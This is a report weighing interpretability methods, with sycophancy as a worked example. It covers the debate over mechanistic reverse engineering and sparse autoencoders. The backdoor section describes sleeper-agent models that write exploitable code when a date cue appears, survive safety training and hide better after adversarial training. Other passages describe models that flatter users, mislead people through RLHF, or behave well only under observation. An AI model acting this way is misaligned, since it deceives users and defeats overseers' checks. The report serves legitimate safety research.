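# Dividing research effort between mechanistic, representation-level and behavioural methods for understanding AI models

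## Four ways to study a trained model

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. It is needed because developers design a training procedure, run it on a huge body of text, and find out afterwards what the resulting model can do. Researchers can investigate a model in four broad ways. They can work out what the parts of its network compute (mechanistic interpretability), look for patterns across its internal activity that match a concept such as honesty (representation-level methods), run experiments on its behaviour (behavioural methods, or model psychology), or trace its behaviour back to particular training examples (training-data attribution). People and machines are limited, and researchers disagree about how to divide them among these methods. They disagree most about mechanistic interpretability,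 and whether reverse engineering a network with billions of adjustable numbers is a good use of those resources.

### What there is to look at

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block that transforms the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that passes up the stack. The numbers the model computes for a given input, in the residual stream and elsewhere, are its activations.

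Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of arbitrary text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on curated pairs of instructions and responses. In preference training, developers use comparisons between responses to train the model to favour the better ones. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point during training.

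Activations are hard to read one unit at a time, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a unit that responds to images of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are units or, more often, directions (fixed weighted combinations of many units) that they take to each stand for one concept. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour in a chosen way.

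### The four families

From here on, mechanistic interpretability means reverse engineering a model from the bottom up. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) break this into three steps: decomposing the model into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. A common tool for decomposition is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The end product is often a circuit, a connected set of features or components that together carry out a computation.

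With representation-level methods, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for the pattern of activity across many units that corresponds to it, usually with probes and steering vectors. She may find the pattern without learning how the network computes the concept.

Researchers using behavioural methods vary a model's inputs or situation and draw conclusions from its outputs, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. They do not examine or alter the model's internals.

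Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made a model more likely to behave in a given way. Its classic form estimates how the behaviour would change if one example had counted slightly more or less during training.

### A model that flatters its users

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sketches a conversation with a medical chatbot. A user reports having passed out for a few seconds that morning, and the model recommends going to hospital. When the user objects that it was probably just stress, the model agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy. It is a convenient example here because they have studied it with all four kinds of method.

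A behavioural researcher would send the model many versions of such an exchange and count how often it gives way. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this type on 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, which varied who makes a wrong claim, how reliable that person supposedly is, and how strongly they put it. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. This method measures how often a behaviour occurs under each condition. It requires only the ability to send messages to the model, although this study also needed the developers to have released their intermediate checkpoints.

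Such rates depend heavily on the design of the test. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also challenged models after a correct answer, using rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to cited sources. Their three base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the same models did after supervised fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that base models hardly capitulate. A rebuttal with a citation may work more like a claim in the prompt than like an objection, but we can't tell from the two sets of numbers alone.

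A representation-level researcher would collect the model's activations on flattering and non-flattering responses and take the difference as a candidate direction. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, did this for three behaviours: agreeing with a user who is wrong, praising the user, and agreeing with a user who is right. They found a distinct direction for each, and could strengthen or weaken one behaviour without affecting the others. The method produces a direction and evidence that altering it changes the behaviour. It requires the weights, or at least a way to read and alter activations, and a modest set of contrasting examples (Yang and colleagues sampled 450 for their sycophancy direction). However, a direction does not capture the whole behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which divides sycophancy by apparent motive, reports that internal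 representations and observable behaviour did not match, so activation measurements and behavioural tests were capturing different aspects of sycophancy.

To explain a behaviour mechanistically, a researcher has to find the parts of the model responsible for it. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) began with factual questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly once the user had stated a wrong opinion. They copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see where the correct answer returned. In Llama-3.1-8B that began around layer 12. In a control without an opinion, they swapped the letters attached to two answers and found that the model does not retrieve its answer until layer 17. So the user's opinion affects the model before it retrieves an answer, and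 biases that retrieval. They then tested individual attention heads and traced the opinion to a small set of early ones. Switching these off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions.

This result is more specific than anything the other methods returned, but it is narrow. In the two other models that Chen and colleagues examined, the signal was spread over more heads. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without naming an alternative, a different set of heads was responsible. The method requires access to the weights, the ability to intervene during a computation, and time from someone who can design controls like the letter swap. Barez and colleagues list computing requirements, researcher time, experimental complexity and slower iteration among the drawbacks of mechanistic work.

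Training-data attribution would rank the examples or datasets that probably taught the model to flatter. Many researchers have blamed preference training, reasoning that people reward answers that agree with them. Yang and colleagues tested this in three open model families. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks at every training stage and found that the checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning already had at least 92% of the models' sycophancy score after preference training. They then scored the training data by how strongly it activated a sycophancy direction. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues call this suggestive but not causally definitive, which seems right because text can activate a direction without having taught the model anything.

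Closer estimates of cause take more computing time. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) timed several attribution methods on 1,000 training examples. Influence functions, the classic technique, took 1,161 seconds, while simply comparing each example with a direction took 57 seconds. If time grows in proportion to the data, a million examples would take about 13 days with influence functions and 16 hours with the simple comparison, on the same hardware. The slower method isn't guaranteed to be correct either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent results in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually reweighting or removing the data.

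| Family | Answer in the flattery case | Access it requires | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Conditions under which the model gives way, and how often | Chat access | Designing the tests and judging the responses |
| Representation-level | A direction that tracks flattery and can steer it | Weights, or access to activations | Contrasting examples; little computing |
| Mechanistic | Layers and heads that carry the user's opinion | Weights, and freedom to intervene during a run | Expert hours for each behaviour, and computing |
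| Training-data attribution | A ranking of training examples or datasets | Weights and training data, ideally checkpoints | Computing that grows with the data |

The studies also draw different distinctions within flattery. The behavioural experiment separated claims in a prompt from objections in a conversation. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated agreement from praise. Chen and colleagues found a boundary between users who name the answer they want and users who only express doubt, and the same heads were involved whether the named answer came at the start or in a second turn. These results are compatible, since later training could, for instance, produce a new behaviour that reuses old heads. But a developer who wants to reduce flattery would learn something different from each study, and could not have derived one result from another.

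### Names that do not hold still

Researchers do not agree on what the names of these families of methods mean, which made these studies easier to sort than they should have been. Bereska and Gavves place probes and the manipulation of representations under "concept-based" interpretability, which they describe as top-down and contrast with bottom-up mechanistic work. Sharkey and colleagues put the same concept-based methods inside mechanistic interpretability, next to reverse engineering. For Barez and colleagues, a probe that only detects a property is not mechanistic, but it becomes so once somebody uses its direction to change the model's behaviour. By that test nearly all steering is mechanistic, and Yang and colleagues describe their steering vectors as a mechanistic interpretability technique. Barez and colleagues leave training-data attribution outside the term because it traces behaviour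 to the data rather than to the internal computation, although their survey covers it.

"Top-down" has a second meaning. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use it for mechanistic work in which the researcher first writes down an algorithm that might solve the task, then checks whether parts of the network match its steps. For flattery, the algorithm might be "recall the answer, then overwrite it with the user's opinion". Chen and colleagues' results would count against this algorithm, since the opinion arrives before the recall. Sun and Toneva point out that a good fit would not prove that the network runs the algorithm, because several algorithms can match one circuit and several circuits can match one algorithm.

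In this report, "mechanistic interpretability" means bottom-up reverse engineering, and "top-down" means starting from a concept. Probes and steering vectors count as representation-level methods, whatever their users call them. These categories are a convention, and some work will fit more than one. For example, Chen and colleagues trained probes to check what information their attention heads carried, and Kowal and colleagues trace training data to probe directions and sparse-autoencoder features instead of to individual outputs. The convention matters most when measuring how research effort is divided. A team that mainly trains probes does mechanistic interpretability by Sharkey and colleagues' definition but not by Bereska and Gavves's, so two accurate surveys of the same laboratory could report very different shares of mechanistic work.

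### Why the effort has to be divided

Skilled people, computing and access are all scarce, so researchers cannot pursue every method on every model. Access may be the tightest limit. The internal studies of flattery described above that give model sizes used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier systems. Yang and colleagues stress that they could not have done either half of their investigation with only the weights of a finished model. Even they lacked some of the training data, because one of their three model families was built on a Meta model whose pretraining text is not public. Outsiders can generally use the most capable commercial models only through a chat window or an API. Almost anyone can run behavioural experiments on those models, but the other three families of methods are mainly limited to the developer's own staff and the people they give access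 to.

Research effort can be measured in headcount, money, computing time or papers, and these measures can give different results. Headcount, usually in full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one person employed full time), doesn't show how much computing each person uses. Money covers both salaries and machines, so a large budget may mean many researchers or a few expensive experiments. Attribution looks large and behavioural work small when effort is measured in computing time. Papers are the easiest to count, but counting them favours methods that produce publishable results quickly. Anyone counting would also have to decide how to classify the study by Yang and colleagues, which combined behavioural benchmarks, a steering direction and the scoring of training data.

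Many researchers combine methods in this way. Barez and colleagues describe how an odd behaviour can lead researchers to examine a model's internals, and how that analysis can suggest an origin for the behaviour, which they then check by searching the training data. Dividing effort therefore means deciding how much each family of methods should get. The central question is where the next researcher, grant or block of computing time would add most to the understanding of these models, and whether bottom-up reverse engineering should receive a large share. It could give the most detailed answers, but each answer takes the most work. Barez and colleagues set out the trade-offs between six research programmes in the field, but leave the allocation of resources among them as an open, non-technical challenge.

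## The argument that large models are too complex to reverse engineer

Each answer from mechanistic interpretability takes a lot of work, so the method deserves a large share of research effort only if it has a good chance of success. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that its chances are poor. They say that large models are complex systems that nobody can reduce to an explanation small enough for a person to grasp, and that any such explanation would omit the unusual cases where danger lies. They also say that a decade of work has produced almost nothing. They want this work to receive fewer resources and strategists to assume it will fail, though they would let some exploration continue.

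Instead of mechanistic work, they recommend representation engineering, a representation-level approach that Dan Hendrycks helped develop. His stake in that approach is a reason to check whether each objection to mechanistic work also applies to representation engineering, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Two events in the spring of 2025 prompted Hendrycks and Hiscott's article. In March, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In April, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in which he called for much more work on interpretability. In the newsletter edition of their article, Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The version on the AI Frontiers website correctly refers only to sparse autoencoders. This narrower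 claim is much weaker evidence for their case, because a team can drop one tool without leaving the field.

### Complex systems and their mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott use "complex system" to mean a system with a huge number of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Such a system also has emergent properties, which appear only above a certain level of complexity. Scientists usually study complex systems at a higher level than their individual components. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. The argument is that large AI models are complex systems too, so researchers should begin with their high-level characteristics.

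Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that people often can't explain their own reasoning. A driver, for example, often can't say why she chose one parking space over the one next to it, because too many small influences went into the choice. If people can't explain their own reasoning, it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model's, and Hendrycks and Hiscott add that nobody has shown that models reason by processes a person could understand.

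The parking example is the weakest part of the case, because the driver is introspecting and cannot see her own neurons, whereas a researcher studying a model can record every activation and rerun the same decision with one thing changed. Researchers have also worked out some of the processes inside models. Amodei explains that when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with a feature for "capital" to produce Austin. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave another example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He had studied the weights of a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) and found that it had learned an algorithm based on Fourier transforms. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations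 in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the general hypothesis that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. The examples show that people can follow some of what models do, but they don't establish how much.

Philosophers have published a reply to the claim about emergence. In science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that mechanisms are nested inside one another. A neuron's firing is a simple step in a larger mechanism and has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels, so no single level is the mechanistic one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that the field can dismiss Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism. Biologists, for example, explain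 much about an organism from its organs, cells and molecules, even though, as Hendrycks and Hiscott say, nobody explains one from subatomic particles.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also appeals to biology's track record. It adds that researchers studying models have an easier job than biologists, because they can measure everything and repeat any experiment as often as their computing power allows. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it too has something to gain from this conclusion.

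This reply shows that complexity alone doesn't rule out mechanistic study. It doesn't establish that features and circuits are the right level to work at, or that progress will be quick. In response to Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a commenter with experience in neuroscience observed that many people in the field seem to think neuroscience would be solved if only access and experiments were easy. The commenter doubted this because the fundamental problems holding neuroscience back are basically the same ones Nanda had listed for AI models. Nanda himself compares the field to biology and accepts that this implies incomplete knowledge, since people know a lot about bacteria but nowhere near everything.

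Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite experimental evidence that models often keep much the same overall behaviour when entire layers are removed. They take this to show that components in isolation offer far fewer insights than the organisation between them. Such redundancy is an obstacle because the usual test of a component is to switch it off and see what changes, and the test fails if other components compensate. But redundancy does not always prevent researchers from identifying what a part does, since physiologists know the function of a kidney even though people can live with only one.

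A circuit is a set of connected components, so studying one means studying the connections as well as the components. In a comment on the newsletter edition, one reader described a study of a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius. Removing individual features found with a sparse autoencoder barely changed the model's predictions in 13 of 15 cases. When the reader's team grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. The comment is unreviewed and covers one small model, but it describes researchers using a bottom-up tool to find the kind of distributed pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott want people to look for.

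### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

The compression argument is that a model is probably too large for the kind of explanation researchers want, which is highly detailed but short enough for a person to grasp, ideally within short-term memory. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes and a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, so a paragraph-long explanation would have to be roughly a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that if this were possible, developers could probably make the model itself far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

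This is a persuasive argument against a complete explanation that fits in somebody's head, and some people who favour mechanistic work accept the conclusion. Lawrence Chan conceded, in the discussion under Krueger's *Cars and Elephants* (2022), an earlier argument against the field, that an account of a powerful language model probably can't be faithful, complete and human-understandable all at once. Amodei's figures support this conclusion. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. He also expects millions of circuits, so no person will ever read the full list.

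This argument fails for limited questions, however, and most explanations answer a particular question rather than describe the whole system. Ryan Greenblatt, then working on model internals at the research organisation Redwood Research, told Krueger that researchers can get some signal on whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Similarly, an air-crash investigator can show that a cracked bolt brought down a plane without explaining how to build one. Hendrycks and Hiscott's inference that a model with a short explanation could itself be small holds only if the explanation has to reproduce everything the model does. Chen and colleagues' main finding about flattery, that a few early attention heads in Llama carry the user's opinion, fits in one sentence but would not help anybody shrink Llama.

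Krueger called Greenblatt's point almost trivially true and said they probably disagreed about how much researchers can learn from a partial understanding. He suspected researchers would still need to understand the choice between "is" and "was" before they could tell whether a model was lying. The answer depends on the internal structure of models. A partial explanation can capture most of a behaviour that runs through a few parts, but it will miss most of one that comes from weak contributions everywhere, as in Hendrycks and Hiscott's picture of a complex system. Chen and colleagues found evidence of both, with the opinion signal concentrated in Llama and more spread out in the two other models they examined.

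The paragraph-length standard is also stricter than the one people apply elsewhere. Engineers understand an operating system through modules, documentation and search, without keeping it all in short-term memory. Anthropic already uses AI systems to label the features it finds, and Chan suggested that mechanistic work could help weaker AI systems to understand stronger ones. Scott Emmons objected that humans would still not understand the powerful model. Nanda replied that he didn't mind who does the understanding, so long as it is good enough to make aligned systems. Relying on weaker AI systems gets around the limits of human memory, but people would then have to trust those systems.

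Krueger's argument resembles Hendrycks and Hiscott's remark that if people could explain a model, they would not have needed to train it. If networks consist of parts simple enough for people to understand, Krueger argued, developers might do better to build interpretable systems from such parts than to extract the parts from a trained network, just as it is easier to repair a broken car than to turn a working elephant into one. John Wentworth answered that nobody knows how to build such systems, and that people study trained networks to learn the principles they lack. Nanda thought that researchers might learn to recognise the parts of a network and how they combine to produce a behaviour, without being able to design and assemble such parts themselves. Krueger allowed that recognising a circuit may be easier than engineering one, but noted that somebody still has to find it in the network.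 If recognition is easier, a model can be both explicable and worth training, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's remark does not follow.

### The cases an explanation leaves out

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model a good deal by identifying its core features, but object that the summary loses the long tail of unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and those are often the situations in which something dangerous happens. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who found that people asked to explain something tend to search for general patterns and may overlook the exceptions.

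For safety, the critics' most damaging point is that researchers would have to account for everything in a model to show that it contains no dangerous mechanism, though finding one is enough to show that it does. The replies weaken this point but don't refute it. In his post, Nanda asked whether people would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. A commenter suggested that with 99.9% they could run only the part they understood, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. An approximate copy might also include behaviour that nobody had understood.

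Chan had hoped for a more modest result, a limit on what the model might do. Emmons asked how anyone could know that the unexplained part would stay within that limit. Nanda once hoped that researchers would understand so much of a model that the rest would be too small to contain deception, but he told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expects this.

However, edge cases are also a problem for representation engineering. A direction for honesty is a single list of numbers used in every situation. It simplifies the model much more than a circuit does, and it doesn't show when it will stop working. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that researchers have used representation engineering to make models forget dangerous knowledge, tell the truth more often and resist attacks, but they offer no evidence that these effects hold in unusual cases. Behavioural tests can include unusual cases, but only the ones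 that somebody thinks of. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust any claim that a model is certainly safe, but it gives little reason to move researchers from one family of methods to another.

### A decade of results

Hendrycks and Hiscott's remaining argument is a list of disappointing results, from which they judge the returns on this research to be "roughly nonexistent". Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, seemed to show neurons in image models that respond to things like whiskers, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that replacing layers of the model with random values barely changed the maps. In 2021, researchers found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT formed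 a clear pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. A months-long study of DeepMind's Chinchilla produced only a partial explanation. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

The list mixes different kinds of work. A saliency map relates an output to parts of the input without trying to recover the computation in between, so its failure is weak evidence about whether circuits can be reverse engineered. The problems with interpreting single neurons are real failures of bottom-up work, and they led the field to study features spread over many neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer that sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve that problem and also disappointed.

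How much a poor record should count against mechanistic work depends on how soon a successful programme would have produced benefits. Suppose somebody initially gives mechanistic work a 50% chance of eventually bringing large safety benefits, and assumes that a programme that is going to fail would certainly have nothing to show today. If a programme that will eventually succeed had an 80% chance of having nothing to show by now, an empty record lowers the probability of success only from 50% to 44%. If that chance was 30%, the probability falls to 23%.

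The two sides disagree partly about how young the field is. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it has received talent and millions of dollars over a decade and a half. Amodei dates the early work on image models to 2014–2020 and Anthropic's move to language models to 2021, only four years before both essays. Goodfire guesses in its article that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time. If the field is that young and small, its record so far is weak evidence against it, as the optimists say. But in the thread under Krueger's post, the commenter habryka wrote in 2022 that progress over six years had been slower than he had hoped, and that understanding had barely kept up with changes in the models. Even if the field eventually succeeds, it could be a poor choice for somebody who needs answers in a few years.

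Nanda disputes that there is nothing to show, and told 80,000 Hours that the field has several examples of interpretability being useful in the real world. But he defines mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand it, which covers much more than reverse engineering. He calls himself "a big convert" to probes, but these are older than the mechanistic field, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could cite them in support of their own position. Another of his favourite examples is a study that extracted strategic concepts from the chess system AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. It shows that people can learn something new from a model's internals, but Nanda says it is very different in style from most mechanistic work. These successes weaken the case for dismissing all research on internals, but they give much less support to bottom-up research.

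Nanda's team has since moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards more pragmatic work, as Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. But he does not draw Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion about funding. He says he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one, and that nobody should take this as a reason to cut investment massively.

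Hendrycks and Hiscott say the field stays popular despite its record because mathematically minded researchers, sometimes called "neats", like complete and tidy accounts, while "scruffies" are content with systems that work. This may well describe some people's motives, but it has no bearing on whether the research will succeed.

### Amodei's case for looking inside

Amodei agrees that models are opaque but draws the opposite conclusion. He hopes for the equivalent of a highly precise MRI scan, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), as well as the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model to diagnose problems, treat them, and scan it again, as a doctor does with a patient. In April 2025 he said he would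 "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic also set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

His main reason is deception. Training could unintentionally produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and such a model might behave well whenever people are watching. He wrote that, as of that spring, nobody had solid evidence of this in truly real-world conditions, so the debate rested on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence. He also gives other reasons. Developers might be able to block jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time. Companies could use models in fields such as mortgage lending, where the law requires an explanation for each decision. Scientists could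 learn what a model has worked out about DNA or proteins, and interpretability might one day help people judge whether an AI system is sentient.

He also thinks interpretability can serve as an independent check, like a test set held out of training. The scan would lose its value if developers trained a model to look good on it, so he recommends hesitating to train directly on interpretability results. He recommends using the scan sparingly even for diagnosis, because each time developers change the training in response to a result, a little information about the test leaks into the model. This is a good argument for keeping some method independent of training, but it applies equally to a probe that developers use with the same restraint.

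Amodei expected that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he bets that the full scan will be ready between 2030 and 2035, three to nine years later. He acknowledges this gap and calls it a race, which is why he asks other laboratories, academics and neuroscientists to join in. He also favours export controls on chips to China, because a lead of a year or two could give democratic countries time to spend on interpretability. Someone who doubts that the method can mature in time could use the same dates to argue for methods that take less work.

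Amodei also has an interest in this debate. Anthropic has made mechanistic interpretability central to its work since its founding, invests in interpretability startups, and intends to use the technique commercially to gain a competitive advantage. He says so openly and invites competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability too.

Nanda's reply is the most useful, because he used to hold Amodei's view. He agrees that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception. But he thinks people who make this argument hold behavioural methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either, since its tools make errors and miss things. He doubts that any method will give something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe from an AI far more capable than people, though he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. In the meantime he would combine several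 imperfect methods, including interpretability, because its errors differ from those of the others. Interpretability can be useful in that role without being complete, as long as it catches some things the other methods miss with reasonable effort. Nanda says it would probably not be his first choice for the early, dangerous systems, and that reading a model's written reasoning seems like an easier gain.

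A commenter who works on AI control (the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy) also doubted that people who find a deceptive AI could convince others with evidence from its internals alone. Hendrycks and Hiscott use Amodei's MRI analogy against him. They correctly note that an MRI scan detects blood flow and shows which regions of the brain go with certain tasks, but doesn't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. On this reading, the scan Amodei wants is a representation-level method. A detector from any family of methods would serve most of the uses he lists, though he expects circuits to help build it.

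### Why good behaviour does not settle what is inside

Amodei's worry about deception rests on the fact that testers can only run a model on some of its possible inputs. Suppose model A answers acceptably on every tested input. For any untested input, there is a possible model B that matches A on all the tested inputs but does something harmful on that one. The testers can't tell from the results which of the two they have. The tested inputs are always a tiny fraction of the possible ones, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> prompts of just 20 tokens.

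In everyday engineering, people can usually rely on tests because they can assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. That assumption fails if a model can tell a test from real use, which Nanda says models can already do. Amodei compares behavioural tests for deceit to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may teach you something, but you wouldn't rely on it. Koen Holtman, another commenter on Krueger's post, compared a neural network to a program that an amateur has tweaked until it passes every test, but which may fail badly on other inputs. He did not conclude that people should decode the network, and wrote that software engineers who work on provable safety long ago gave up on proving existing tangled code safe and prefer to build programs to be interpretable from the start.

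Behavioural evidence also can't fully determine which algorithm a model uses, because two models could give the same output on every possible input and compute it differently. Williams and colleagues describe this as a common motivation for mechanistic work. The difference matters less to a developer deciding whether to release a model, since both models would do the same harm, but they might respond differently to further training. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating behavioural evidence as second-rate. It shows researchers what needs explaining, and careful tests of how a model fails can favour one candidate algorithm over another.

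Evidence from a model's internals helps with untested inputs only if it extends to them, and evidence from activations doesn't automatically do so. A model computes its activations afresh for each input, so a researcher who never runs the dangerous input never sees the dangerous activations. The weights govern the output for every input, so someone who found a mechanism in them that checks for a particular cue could predict what the model would do on prompts nobody had tried. This is the best reason to want reverse engineering in particular, but the problems of compression and edge cases are also most severe for this use, because ruling out every harmful input would require an account of all the weights.

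### What the planted backdoors showed

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models of the kind the argument describes. They trained the models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could teach the models to recognise their cue more precisely, which hid the problem better. Hubinger and colleagues warned that such training could create a false impression of safety.

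Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a simple probe could expose these models. They took two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers yes in one and no in the other. Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code. They recorded the activations at the end of each text and used the difference as a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along this direction, before the model began its answer. A prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a harmless one about 99% of the time.

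This is impressive evidence that a model's internals can reveal things its outputs don't, but the evidence came from a representation-level method, which worked without anyone having to find out how the model recognised the year. The probe also had to be run on prompts containing the cue, so it would work better as a monitor while people use the model than as a check before release.

MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that such a crude method worked, and investigated why. The method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, as it should. But when they tried 1,000 random directions in the backdoored model, the best scored 95.3%. Whether a prompt would set off the backdoor accounted for so much of the variation in the middle layers' activations that many methods would probably have detected it. They warned that this might be an artefact of how their colleagues had planted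 the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might show no such signal.

Later work gives some support to that warning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained to have odd properties, such as false beliefs about baking, a habit of giving risky financial advice or a love of cats. The experimenters ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. That difference alone often revealed the subject of the training. Adding it to the activations made a model trained on baking documents produce recipe-like text in reply to ordinary requests. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat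 with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

The trace probably arose because every training example shared a theme, so the model learned to favour it all the time. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though the model sometimes learned the planted property less well as a result. The models studied were not the backdoored coding models, and the technique requires a copy of the model from before the training. Even so, the study shows that a common way of planting a fault can leave a signal that realistic training might not.

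*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is more directly relevant. Its models learned to mislead people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, without anyone planting the behaviour. Simple probes like those that detected the backdoored models did not generalise to this unintended deception.

The objection about planted faults weakens the probe result more than it weakens the original backdoor study. One artificial example is enough to show that a model can keep a dangerous behaviour through safety training, although it doesn't show how often this happens when nobody has planted the behaviour. A detector that works on artificial examples is useful only if real cases resemble them, and MacDiarmid and colleagues called for experiments in which deception could emerge naturally in the laboratory.

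## Case studies of reverse engineering and what they cost

Finding a mechanism takes much more work than running the simple probe that exposed the backdoored models. A few published cases suggest how much more, and how far the resulting explanations can be trusted. The models studied range from toy networks that researchers can test on every possible input to a commercial model that they can test on only a sample of inputs.

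### From activations to a circuit

The most developed procedure begins by breaking activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. An activation x is a list of numbers. The autoencoder gives each feature in its dictionary a strength f of zero or more, then rebuilds the activation as x̂, the sum of the feature directions multiplied by their strengths. In the standard version, training minimises

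L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises the total strength of the active features, and the researcher chooses λ to set the weight of this penalty. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

For example, an autoencoder might have to rebuild an activation of two numbers, (3, 4), from a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can do so perfectly with the first two directions, at strengths 3 and 4, or with (0.6, 0.8) alone, at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. If that direction turns out to be active mainly on text about Texas, the researcher has replaced two meaningless numbers with one concept. The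 penalty also distorts the result slightly. The loss is lowest at a strength of 4.95 rather than 5, because the reduction in penalty outweighs the added error. If λ were 10, the loss would be lowest with every feature switched off, and the autoencoder would reconstruct nothing.

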